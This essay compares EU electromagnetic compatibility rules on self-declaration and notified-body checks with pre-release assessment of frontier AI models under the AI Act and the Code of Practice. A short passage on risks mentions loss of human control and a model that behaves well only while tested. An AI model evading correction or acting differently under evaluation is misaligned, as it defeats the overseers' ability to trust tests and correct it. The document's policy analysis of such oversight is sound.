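# Self-declaration or independent certification: what the EU's electromagnetic compatibility rules suggest for assessing frontier AI before release

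## Electromagnetic interference, CE marking and the question of who checks

Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the ability of electrical equipment to work in its surroundings without disturbing other equipment or being disturbed by it. The European Union has had an EMC law since 1989. Under the current version, a company that makes a lamp, a washing machine or a power tool can assess the product itself, sign a declaration that it complies and put it on sale without an official checking it first. The 1989 law required an outside body's opinion for some products, but a 2004 revision made this optional.

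Could the same division of work suit frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time? The obvious weakness in the comparison is that EMC law governs a physical phenomenon, which an engineer can measure with an antenna and a receiver, and does not cover safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/30/EU* (2014), now in force, expressly leaves the safety of equipment to other legislation. People who want frontier AI assessed before release are worried mainly about safety, and about dangers that have no agreed unit of measurement.

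### A lamp and a radio

A cheap LED lamp can silence a digital radio in the same kitchen. LEDs run on low-voltage direct current, so the lamp needs a small circuit to convert the mains supply, and such circuits commonly work by switching the current on and off many thousands of times a second. The abrupt switching produces unwanted higher frequencies, called harmonics, and some of them can fall in the bands that broadcasters use. The energy escapes through the air as radio waves or travels along the house wiring, which then acts as an aerial. A few inexpensive filter components would block most of it. If the maker left them out, the radio picks up the lamp's noise along with the broadcast, and it goes silent if the noise is strong enough.

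*What is electromagnetic compatibility?*, a guide from DSB, the Norwegian authority in charge of EMC, lists radios that cut out when someone turns on LED lights among the typical problems. *Interference due to lights*, a page from the British advice service Radio and TV Help, says that switching to another make of LED lamp sometimes cures the trouble, so a good deal evidently depends on the lamp's design. Much of the case for having a law is that buyers can't see this difference in the shop, and may never notice it at home if the affected radio belongs to a neighbour.

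The law controls emissions and immunity. Emissions are the disturbance that a product puts out; immunity is its ability to go on working as intended when disturbance reaches it. The kitchen lamp fails on emissions. A lamp that flickers whenever the electricity meter sends a reading (another of DSB's examples) seems to be short of immunity. Limits on both are necessary, because even a very well-built radio can't pick a weak station out of noise on the station's own frequency, and no lamp emits nothing whatever. (Strictly, the EMC directive covers the lamp and not the radio. Radio equipment has a directive of its own, with EMC requirements meant to give the same level of protection.)

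Interference can disrupt safety communications as well as radio programmes. Ofcom (2020), the UK communications regulator, traced a loss of air traffic control messages near Glasgow to four "vintage" light bulbs that a householder had recently bought online. When the bulbs were lit, aircraft crews passing the house at between 6,000 and 10,000 feet could not hear the controllers over the noise. DSB reports that lighting at a museum in Trondheim interfered with approach systems at the nearby airport, and that tunnel lighting has blocked the emergency network.

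So the law separates EMC from safety, even though the same physical interference can affect both. The legislators seem to have known this, since the directive allows member states to take special measures, for safety reasons, to protect radio stations that safeguard life or property. The legal distinction is still firm. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive 2014/30/EC* (2023) describes the directive as "not a health and safety or environment related Directive", and points to the separate laws on machinery, low-voltage equipment and general product safety that apply alongside it.

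The Glasgow case also shows that interference can usually be corrected after it appears. Someone noticed the problem, and Ofcom's engineers traced it to bulbs at one address, although they needed flight-tracking software, vehicle-mounted receivers and finally a search on foot. The interference stopped as soon as the bulbs were removed. Any argument that cites EMC as a success for self-declaration needs to take these advantages into account.

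### Essential requirements and private standards

European legislators used to write the technical details of products into the law itself. The European Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), attributes this largely to a lack of confidence in the rigour of businesses on public health and safety. Passing these laws was slow because, until 1986, national governments had to agree unanimously on each text.

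In 1979, after Germany had kept a French blackcurrant liqueur off its market, the Court of Justice ruled that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A government could refuse it only for failing some essential requirement. Governments therefore had to accept goods that they could not vouch for and had little reason to trust.

National ministers responded on 7 May 1985 with the Council of the European Communities' *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985). Under this approach, legislators state only the essential requirements, which are the general results a product must achieve. For example, a lamp's emissions must, roughly, not stop radios and other equipment from working as intended. Private standards bodies, chiefly CENELEC in the electrical field, decide how much the lamp may emit, at which frequencies and at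 what distance. Industry takes an active part in these bodies, along with consumer and worker representatives.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard written by a European standards body at the European Commission's request and cited by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. Makers don't have to follow it, but a product that does gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This approach needs fewer directives. The Commission's handbook counts some 27 of the new kind, which open up whole sectors to trade, against about 700 traditional ones for industrial products.

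Under the 1985 bargain, the ministers wanted an attestation from an independent body where no standard existed or where a maker preferred its own criteria ("for example in cases of innovation"). The maker's own word was enough when it could be checked against a public standard. EMC law has since loosened the link between standards and self-declaration, but the original reasoning bears directly on AI. A more basic limit in the handbook is that the whole approach is appropriate only where the product area or the hazards are "suitable for standardisation". Interference plainly is, but it is much less clear whether the hazards of a frontier AI model are.

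### What the CE mark means

Conformity assessment is the procedure a maker uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. EU legislators choose the procedure for each type of product from a common list, now set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The procedures range from least to most stringent, with stricter ones meant for riskier products.

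Under self-declaration, the lightest procedure, the maker does the whole assessment alone and signs a declaration on its sole responsibility. The legislators said they left assessment to the maker because it has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". Stricter procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under a particular EU law. Medical devices and some machinery are typical cases. The maker pays for the assessment and remains responsible for the product whatever the notified body concludes.

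The maker puts the letters CE on the base of the lamp at the end of this process. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance for businesses explains that no central EU body grants permission. Some products also carry a notified body's four-digit number beside the letters. The letters alone, as on an ordinary lamp, are the maker's own statement that the product complied when it first went on sale.

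Many shoppers take the CE mark for a seal of official approval. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned that consumers could not assume a CE-marked product was safe, and called the system "not watertight". It found that, on average, 800 products a year had to be taken off the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. That figure is of limited use because it covers every kind of CE-marked product, is given without the total on sale, and depends heavily on how hard anyone looks for unsafe products.

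Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order their correction or withdrawal. Self-declaration relies on these checks because they are normally the first time an official might examine the product. Few products are checked, however. According to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. The 2024 figure comes to roughly 46,000 products across the Union. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024, as parcels from online shops multiplied. The Commission has concluded that market surveillance is insufficient.

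Under the framework, the CE mark also refers only to the product as it was when the maker first placed it on the EU market. If somebody else alters it afterwards, the maker may no longer be responsible for it. This is rarely a problem for a lamp, but it is for goods that people repair or recycle, and Ashton notes the Commission's finding that such products might need assessment at later stages of their lives. The Commission's programme for 2026 scheduled proposals to revise the framework for the third quarter. A single assessment point suits an AI model much less well than it suits these goods, because the developer may alter the model many times after release.

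### Frontier AI and the moment of release

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model is good at predicting text, writing code or solving problems. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The EU's AI Act covers these models under the legal category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

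General-purpose AI models fit awkwardly into product law. The EMC directive requires equipment to comply when people install it properly and use it for its intended purpose. If a product has several configurations, the maker may test only the one likely to cause the most disturbance and the one most susceptible to it. A lamp maker can usually identify these, but the developer of a frontier model supplies the same model to novelists, chemists and software firms, and can't list in advance what they will ask of it, let alone identify the worst case.

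Release is the point at which people outside the company can first use the model, whether through an app, through a programming interface (a channel by which other companies' software sends it requests), or by downloading the file itself. This is close to what EU law calls placing on the market, the first supply of a product in the Union in the course of business, paid or free. A check "before release" therefore takes place after the model is trained and before the public has it. It does not address the developer's own use of the model inside the company before then, which can also give rise to at least some of the risks.

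The risks that such a check would address are the severe ones. Could the model give someone without specialist training real help in making a biological or chemical weapon? Could it find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, for a criminal or with hardly any human direction? Loss of human control is harder to pin down. It means that a model acts towards ends its developers did not intend, and that people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it off. A model that behaved well only while it was under test would be especially troublesome here, since the test is what the assessor has to go on. (Bias, copyright and jobs are serious disputes as well, but they are not what people mainly have in mind when they argue over a safety check before release.)

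Developers and outside testers look for these dangers with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what safeguards can stop it from doing. An evaluation may well produce a score, but there is no generally accepted limit to compare it with, as there is for a lamp's electromagnetic emissions.

EMC is a favourable case for self-declaration because the hazard is measurable, the standards are settled and the stakes are mostly modest. Evidence that self-declaration has run into trouble there should therefore count for more than evidence that it has worked well, which wouldn't show that it would work for frontier AI. EU product law as a whole doesn't favour leaving everything to the maker, since legislators require notified bodies for many of the riskier products.

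There are roughly three views on who should check a frontier model. Supporters of self-declaration want the developer to test its own model, document the results and take legal responsibility for them, though the authorities could check afterwards. Supporters of an independent check want a qualified outsider to examine and approve the model before the public can use it. Supporters of continuing supervision want a public authority to monitor the developer and the model for as long as the model is in use, with the power to demand new tests, changes or withdrawal.

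## How the EMC directives divide the work between maker and outside body

The European Union has had three EMC directives since 1989, each replacing the one before. The rules on who checks compliance before sale have changed much more than the essential requirements on emissions and immunity, which have stayed nearly the same.

### 1989: an outside body where no standard applied

By the late 1980s some member states had compulsory limits on interference. According to the preamble of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/336/EEC* (1989), these limits did not necessarily protect people better in one country than in another, but their differences hindered trade. The directive replaced them from 1 January 1992 and gave makers three routes to the market.

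Self-declaration was the plainest. Article 10(1) opened it to any maker that had applied the harmonised standards or, in areas that had none, a national standard that the Commission had accepted for the purpose. The maker issued a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product or its packaging, and held the declaration ready for the authorities for ten years. No outside body took part. (The Commission's 2023 evaluation of EMC law describes self-assessment as impossible under the 1989 directive. Article 10(1) shows otherwise.)

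A maker needed an outside body if it had not applied the standards, had applied them only in part, or had no standard to follow for its product. Article 10(2) required these makers to assemble a technical construction file, which described the product, set out the procedures used to make sure it met the requirements, and included a technical report or certificate from a competent body. The file had to be ready as soon as the product went on sale. The maker still signed a declaration, stating that the product matched the one in the file.

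A competent body had to have trained staff, suitable equipment, technical competence, independence from everyone with an interest in the product, and liability insurance. In the directive, the Council of the European Communities didn't specify which tests the body had to run, whether it had to see the product at all, or what should happen if the body refused to give a favourable opinion. The body could issue either a report or a certificate.

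The law put the bargain of 1985 into effect by requiring an outside check where the standards left a gap, regardless of the product's complexity. A simple gadget needed a competent body if no standard covered it, while an elaborate machine that followed the standards in full did not.

Radio transmitters and certain telecommunications equipment had to go through type examination even if the maker had followed a standard. The maker could sign its declaration only after a notified body had examined the type of equipment and certified that it complied. For the telecommunications equipment, the preamble gives the need for "efficient protection" as the reason, without elaborating. It may have mattered that a transmitter emits radio waves on purpose and that a faulty terminal can cause problems on a shared network. After 1999, both kinds of equipment moved from the EMC directive to a separate law.

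### 2004 and 2014: the outside body becomes optional

The European Union's *Directive 2004/108/EC* (2004) ended the compulsory use of outside bodies for everything that EMC law still covered. From 20 July 2007, any maker could declare its own product compliant, whether or not it had applied a standard. The directive also removed the competent bodies from the law, and its table matching old provisions to new ones has a dash beside their definition.

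Technical documentation partly took their place. Under the 1989 rules, a maker that followed the standards had to keep only its declaration. The 2004 directive required technical documentation from every maker, and one that departed from the standards had to explain what it had done instead, with its own assessment, design calculations and test reports. Any maker could still ask a notified body to review the documentation. It could choose which aspects of the requirements the body should review, and the body's statement covered only those.

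The preamble is the closest the directive comes to giving the Commission's case for dropping the outside check, and it offers little explanation. It traces the revision to a programme called Simpler Legislation for the Internal Market and a later consultation, which together had shown a need to "complete, reinforce and clarify" the 1989 framework. None of those verbs obviously implies removing a check. The preamble then states that assessment should be the maker's responsibility, "without any need to involve an independent conformity assessment body", but gives no reason. A likely explanation is that EMC testing had become routine by then and standards covered most ordinary products, but the directive does not make that argument.

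The same preamble names the 1985 resolution as the source of the directive's principles. This is a little odd, because the resolution called for independent attestation where a maker had no standard to follow, and the 2004 directive removed that requirement. People who cite EMC as a model of the EU's approach to products should say which version of the rules they mean.

In 2014 the European Parliament and Council kept the maker's freedom to choose a procedure and rewrote the optional route. Under Article 14, a maker may self-declare, which is officially called internal production control (Module A), or it may obtain an EU-type examination from a notified body (Module B) and then make sure that production matches the approved design (Module C). It may also mix the two, for instance by sending only the question of emissions to a notified body and assessing immunity itself. The law sets no conditions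 on the choice, regardless of whether a standard exists, how novel the product is, or how much trouble it could cause.

This time the legislators did give a reason. As in the 2008 framework, it was that the maker knows its own product best. That is a fair reason to think the maker is able to assess the product well, but it is irrelevant to whether the maker will want to.

They also tightened the rules for notified bodies, after finding that the 2004 criteria had not ensured a uniformly high level of performance across the Union. A notified body may not design, make, sell or use commercially the products it assesses, or advise on them in ways that compromise its independence. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or how those turn out. So the outside bodies became subject to stricter rules even though no maker had to use one. (Large fixed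 installations, such as the equipment of a whole factory, follow separate rules with no declaration and no CE mark.)

### Self-declaration, step by step

Consider a company that wants to sell an electric food mixer with five speeds and several attachments. Under Module A, it starts with an EMC assessment, working out how the mixer could disturb other equipment and how other equipment could disturb the mixer. The motor and its speed control may send interference through the air and back along the mains lead. The electronics may malfunction when a phone transmits nearby, or when somebody who has picked up static from a carpet touches the casing. The assessment has to cover all the normal conditions in which the company intends people to use the mixer.

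The mixer's five speeds and, say, four attachments make twenty configurations. The annex on Module A requires the maker to confirm that the product complies in every configuration the maker has identified as representative of intended use. The preamble allows testing of only the configuration that causes the most electromagnetic disturbance and the one most susceptible to it. These two may well differ. The mixer might cause the most disturbance at full speed with the dough hook, and be most susceptible at its lowest speed, when the control circuit is working with small signals.

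Testing only the noisiest configuration is sound because emissions can be ranked. If that configuration stays below the limit, the other eighteen do too. But the maker has to identify it without measuring them all, which takes an engineer who understands the circuit or has made some quick preliminary measurements. The maker also draws up the list of configurations, so a use that it did not foresee, or did not count as representative, is left out of the assessment, and nobody else reviews the omission.

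Next, the maker must prepare the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council require it to include a general description, design drawings with the explanations needed to understand them, the results of calculations and examinations, test reports, and a list of the harmonised standards applied. If the maker applied only part of a standard, it must specify which parts, and if it did not apply a standard, it must describe the solutions it adopted instead. The 2014 directive added a requirement for "an adequate analysis and assessment of the risk(s)". The file must allow a market surveillance official to judge whether the mixer complies, although officials will probably never ask to see it.

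Under self-declaration, makers may carry out the assessment themselves or have it carried out for them. The mixer company can therefore hire a laboratory for every measurement and still be using Module A. The laboratory works as the maker's contractor, and its report goes into the maker's file.

The law applies to each mixer sold, not just the prototype, so the maker must control production to ensure that every unit matches the documentation. A purchasing manager who swaps a filter capacitor for a cheaper one can invalidate the assessment. The maker must also take account of changes in the design and in the standards on which its declaration relies.

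The company signs the EU declaration of conformity only after that. This short document identifies the model, gives the maker's name and address, lists the standards or other specifications with their dates, and states that the maker issues it under its sole responsibility. The company puts the CE mark on every mixer before it goes on sale. The company keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years after placing the product on the market and hands them over if an authority makes a reasoned request. It does not have to file them anywhere in advance.

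Importers and distributors add a light check down the supply chain. An importer must make sure the maker has carried out the assessment and drawn up the documentation, and a distributor must verify that the mark and the required documents are there. Neither has to measure anything, but both must hold the product back if they have reason to believe it doesn't comply. If the maker later suspects a fault, it must correct the product immediately, or withdraw or recall it if appropriate.

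### What a notified body examines, and what it leaves to the maker

A maker that chooses Module B applies to a notified body and must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. It provides the same kind of technical documentation as under Module A. The notified body reads this documentation to judge whether the design is adequate, "without examination of a specimen".

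This check is narrower than the word "examination" suggests, because the notified body does not have to run the mixer. The maker, or a laboratory the maker hired, supplies the test reports, and the notified body judges whether they support the conclusion. It can catch a badly chosen configuration, a phenomenon that was left out or a faulty argument. But it may have no way of knowing if a report describes a carefully prepared prototype that differs from the mixers in the shops.

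If the design passes, the body issues a certificate stating its conclusions, any conditions, and the aspects of the requirements that the certificate covers. If the design fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. It also reports the refusal to the national authority that supervises it and to the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the maker to find a more lenient one. Still, Article 14 does not seem to stop the maker from using Module A to declare the same mixer compliant on its own responsibility. The maker would be taking a considerable legal risk, since the reasons for the refusal would exist in writing.

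The certificate leaves a good deal to the maker. Under Module C the maker alone ensures that the manufactured mixers match the approved type, and it still signs the declaration, affixes the CE mark and keeps the file for ten years. It alone answers for any aspect that it did not submit. The notified body draws up a report on its evaluation as well, but it needs the maker's agreement to release it. (The Commission and the member states can obtain the results on request.)

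The notified body stays involved after it issues the certificate. The maker must tell it about every modification that may affect compliance, and each one needs additional approval. The notified body must keep up with the state of the art and tell the maker if the approved design may have fallen behind it. Under Module A, the maker handles such changes alone.

People who call for an independent check of frontier AI models usually want an outside body to test the model itself. The optional outside check in EMC law is a review of documents, so it offers little precedent for such testing.

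### The mixer on the test site

Engineers state the strength of a radiated disturbance in decibels relative to one microvolt per metre, written dBµV/m. If *E* is the field strength in microvolts per metre, the figure in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(*E*). An extra 6 dB means roughly double the field strength, and an extra 20 dB means ten times as much. The directives contain no such figures, and the values below are illustrative rather than taken from any particular standard.

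Suppose that a harmonised standard covers food mixers and sets a limit of 30 dBµV/m at a distance of ten metres, for the band that includes 100 MHz. That is a field of about 32 microvolts per metre. The company runs its prototype at full speed with the dough hook, places an antenna ten metres away and connects it to a measuring receiver. The receiver shows a voltage of 22 dBµV. To get the field strength, the engineer adds 12 dB for the antenna's known response and 2 dB for the loss in the cable:

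22 + 12 + 2 = 36 dBµV/m.

The prototype is 6 dB over the limit, so its field is about twice as strong as the standard allows. The company adds a filter to the motor circuit and measures again. The receiver now shows 12 dBµV, which gives 26 dBµV/m, or 4 dB below the limit. (A real test would cover many frequencies, several directions and the disturbance on the mains lead. Immunity needs separate tests, in which the engineer exposes the mixer to interference and watches whether it goes on working.)

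If the mixer also passes the rest of the standard, it gains the presumption of conformity under both the rules in force in 1992 and the current ones, and the maker can declare compliance without an outside body. The main difference is that the current rules require the maker to keep the test report and the rest of the technical documentation along with the declaration.

Without the standard, the mixer would still produce 26 dBµV/m at ten metres, but the figure of 30 would have no legal standing. Only the essential requirement that other equipment must be able to work as intended would apply, and the company would have to derive a numerical limit from it.

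It might reason as follows. The nearest radio that matters is a neighbour's, three metres away through a wall. In open space the field is stronger at three metres than at ten by 20 × log₁₀(10/3), or about 10.5 dB, so the mixer produces roughly 36.5 dBµV/m at the radio, ignoring the wall. Suppose the local station arrives at 60 dBµV/m and clear reception requires it to be 20 dB stronger than any interference. The limit at the radio is then 40 dBµV/m, and the mixer passes by 3.5 dB.

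Somebody else could object that the law should protect listeners in places where the station's signal is only 54 dBµV/m. The radio can then tolerate no more than 34 dBµV/m of interference, and the same mixer fails by 2.5 dB. Both parties accept the measurement and the arithmetic but disagree about whose reception deserves protection. The limit in the standard had already settled that question for everyone.

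Under the 1989 directive, the company would have had to put its reasoning into a technical construction file and obtain a report or certificate from a competent body before selling the mixer, so an outsider could have questioned the 60 dBµV/m. Under the 2014 directive, the company writes the same reasoning into its own documentation and signs. It can pay a notified body to review the argument about emissions, but it doesn't have to. It does lose the presumption of conformity, so if an authority later challenges the mixer, the company will have to defend the argument without a standard to support it.

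The 1989 directive was quite strict in an intermediate case, where the standard exists but the company has room to test only at three metres. The company measures 36.5 dBµV/m there and converts the result to 26 at ten metres. The conversion is physically reasonable, but as the European Union later spelled out in the preamble of the 2004 directive, complying with a standard includes demonstrating compliance by the methods the standard describes or refers to. If those methods call for ten metres, the company has applied the standard only in part, which in 1989 was enough to require a competent body. Today the company just records the departure in its file.

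A frontier AI developer is much closer to the mixer company without a standard. It may have careful measurements, but without an accepted limit, the choice of assumptions can decide the result. Applied to AI, the 1989 rule would send the developer to an outside body, while the 2014 rule would leave it to make its own argument. EMC law therefore offers a precedent for either approach, but the 2014 rule came after the field had had decades to agree on its measurements.

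### When a compliant product turns out to interfere

The safeguard procedure covers products already on sale under a declaration or a certificate. It has existed since 1989, and in all three directives it can end with a finding that the standard itself is deficient.

Suppose the mixer meets the standard, at 26 dBµV/m against a limit of 30, but radios near it still fall silent because a new broadcasting service uses weaker signals than the standard was designed to protect. Under the current rules, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate the mixer if it has sufficient reason to believe that the mixer endangers the interests protected by the directive. If the authority concludes that the mixer does not comply, it requires the company to correct the mixer, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from buyers within a reasonable period. The company must then take corrective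 action for every affected mixer it has sold anywhere in the Union.

If the company does not do enough, the authority bans or restricts sales in its own country, or orders a withdrawal or recall, and informs the Commission and the other member states. It must state whether the cause is the product's failure to meet the requirements or shortcomings in the harmonised standard. The other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and every member state must take appropriate action against the mixer. If a government objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, the measure extends to the whole Union. Otherwise, the country responsible must withdraw it.

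If the Commission finds the measure justified and the standard at fault, it also opens a separate procedure against the standard. Under the European Union's 2004 rules, the Commission could decline to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, publish it with restrictions, leave it in place or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, the mixer's maker and others that rely on the standard lose the presumption of conformity. In the example, the authorities would be reopening the choice between 60 and 54 dBµV/m that the standard had settled.

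A maker that meets a harmonised standard is therefore in a strong position, but authorities can still act against its equipment. This matters because industry takes an active part in writing the standards. If meeting the standard were a complete defence, authorities could not act against equipment that met a limit set too leniently. In 1989 the Council of the European Communities went further in one respect and required governments to take "appropriate action" against whoever issued a wrong attestation. The wording appears to have covered outside bodies as well as makers.

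The authorities can also act on faulty paperwork without testing the product. If the declaration is missing, the technical documentation is incomplete or the CE mark is improper, a member state can order the maker to correct the problem, and can restrict or withdraw the product if the maker fails to do so. National penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

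The obvious weakness is that the procedure starts only when an authority has a reason to look, and by then thousands of mixers may be in people's kitchens. This delay is usually tolerable for interference, as it was with the bulbs near Glasgow.

### The 2026 amendments

The consolidated text of the EMC directive dated 30 May 2026 leaves Article 14 unchanged, so the maker can still freely choose the procedure. The text does have a new chapter of emergency rules, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2749* (2024) added to it as part of changes to ten product laws. The reference site nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations on products from an EMC perspective* confirms that the changes apply from 30 May 2026.

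The emergency rules apply only after the EU has activated its "internal market emergency mode", designated the product as a crisis-relevant good, and adopted a further act applying the rules to it. If suitable harmonised standards are missing or the crisis makes them hard to use, the Commission may then list alternative standards or write its own "common specifications". A product that follows either gains a presumption of conformity, which makers can no longer rely on once the emergency ends. Member states must also prioritise market surveillance of the products concerned.

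For product laws that require an outside check, the European Union also wanted to let national authorities temporarily authorise crisis goods before a notified body had finished assessing them. The amendments to the EMC directive include no such exemption, presumably because the directive does not require an outside check.

The EU was negotiating a more lasting change in the same months. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a note on a package of amendments to product law, records that negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 9 June 2026 and that the member states' representatives confirmed it on 26 June. The package includes a directive that would bring common specifications into EMC law outside emergencies. In the companion regulation, the negotiators describe them as "an exceptional fall-back solution" for cases where harmonised standards don't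 exist or are insufficient. If no standard covered a mixer, its maker could then follow a limit written by the Commission and regain the presumption of conformity. Following the limit would be voluntary, so the company could still rely on its own argument about the neighbour's radio.

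## What EU law now requires of frontier AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows most of the tools of EMC law, including harmonised standards, notified bodies, a signed declaration and the CE mark. But the notified bodies, the declaration and the mark are for AI systems. A frontier model on its own is not an AI system under the Act, so it needs none of the three.

A model is the file of numbers that training produces, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act defines conformity assessment and the CE mark in terms of systems, but its definition of "placing on the market" also covers models (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that when a company builds a system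 on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

If a recruitment firm buys access to a frontier model and builds a program on it that ranks CVs, the firm has to assess the program as a high-risk AI system. The model's developer has different duties, which apply whether or not anyone uses the model for recruitment.

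### Three routes for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

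For most purposes in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which is self-declaration. One reason the legislators gave was that professional certifiers had little experience with such risks. The recruitment firm checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the program or its documents. It can do this whether or not a harmonised standard exists, as equipment makers have been able to do under the EMC rules since 2007. Unlike those makers, it must also register the program in an EU database before selling it.

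Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, have a stricter rule. Their maker may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications written by the Commission. If the standards don't exist, or the maker has applied them only in part, it needs a notified body. The 1989 EMC directive had essentially the same rule, with competent bodies in the role of notified bodies. EU legislators dropped the rule for EMC in 2004 and brought it back for biometric AI in 2024.

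The notified body also has much stronger powers under the AI Act than under EMC law, where it reviews documents and need not see the product. Annex VII entitles it to see the training data and requires it to run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. So EU law does contain a precedent for outside testing of AI, but it applies to biometric systems such as face recognition.

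AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's own assessment procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote this part of Article 43. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards. If the product has a high-risk AI component, the manufacturer may now take that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the technical requirements for high-risk AI. Under the new text, the AI component does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body.

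A new paragraph of Article 6, in the same regulation, covers products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, and names electromagnetic interference as an example. Needing that assessment does not make the AI inside such a product high-risk. The paragraph is probably aimed at radio equipment, since the EMC directive isn't among the product laws that the AI Act lists. It separates interference from safety, as EMC law has always done.

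### Late standards and a postponed start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said that standards were late and that national authorities were being set up slowly.

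The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CENELEC also writes the EMC standards. The two bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A quality management standard governs how a company organises its work. The recruitment firm could follow it in full and still have a program that ranks applicants badly, because such a standard contains no equivalent of the mixer's limit of 30 dBµV/m.

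The standards that might come closer to a limit were still in development. Nannini and colleagues list drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. In early 2026 none of these had reached the public enquiry stage, and their contents were confidential. That is a drawback because, as the mixer example showed, a standard can settle whose radio reception deserves protection, and a standard on bias will presumably have to settle harder questions of the same kind. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took the matter up in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

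It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The 2026 regulation gives no figure, but its preamble refers to the "delayed establishment" of national frameworks for conformity assessment. The regulation temporarily allows bodies already designated under the product laws to assess high-risk AI in those products, provided that certain of their qualifications have been checked. These bodies have 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. Legislators probably added this measure because too few designated bodies were available.

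Going by the preamble, the temporary power lasts only for those 18 months, which end around the start of 2028, while the rules for AI in products apply from August 2028. The power may still be of some use, because manufacturers will want their certificates before the rules apply. But a body that has not obtained its designation by the time the power ends could be unable to assess anything just as demand peaks.

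### Duties without a certificate

The postponement did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A model counts as one "with systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, or if the Commission designates it.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- to evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
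- to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the Union;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. There is no notified body, no EU declaration of conformity and no CE mark, and the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) observes that the law requires a developer to show that it has tested its model but doesn't require it to involve a third party.

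It is strange that the recruitment firm must complete a formal conformity assessment of a high-risk system that ranks CVs, while the developer of the underlying model, which might help somebody make a weapon, does not have to complete one. Conformity assessment checks a product against fixed requirements for an intended purpose, and a frontier model seems to have neither. A defender of the Act could use this to explain why the familiar procedure fits such models badly, but it is not a reason to do without an outside check.

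Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, but this wording assumes more standardisation than exists. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice adds before release

A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice*, fills the gap for now. Outside experts led the drafting of the code, which appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is the part that concerns frontier models.

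A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agrees to take several steps before placing a model on the market. It first identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer works out scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk that it must already have set out in its own safety framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The developer reports its assessment and its reasons to the AI Office.

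The crucial step is the comparison with the criteria, which the developer sets itself, like the mixer company without a standard. But a developer that signs the code has to commit to its criteria in advance and explain its choice to a regulator, while the mixer company only has to keep its reasoning on file.

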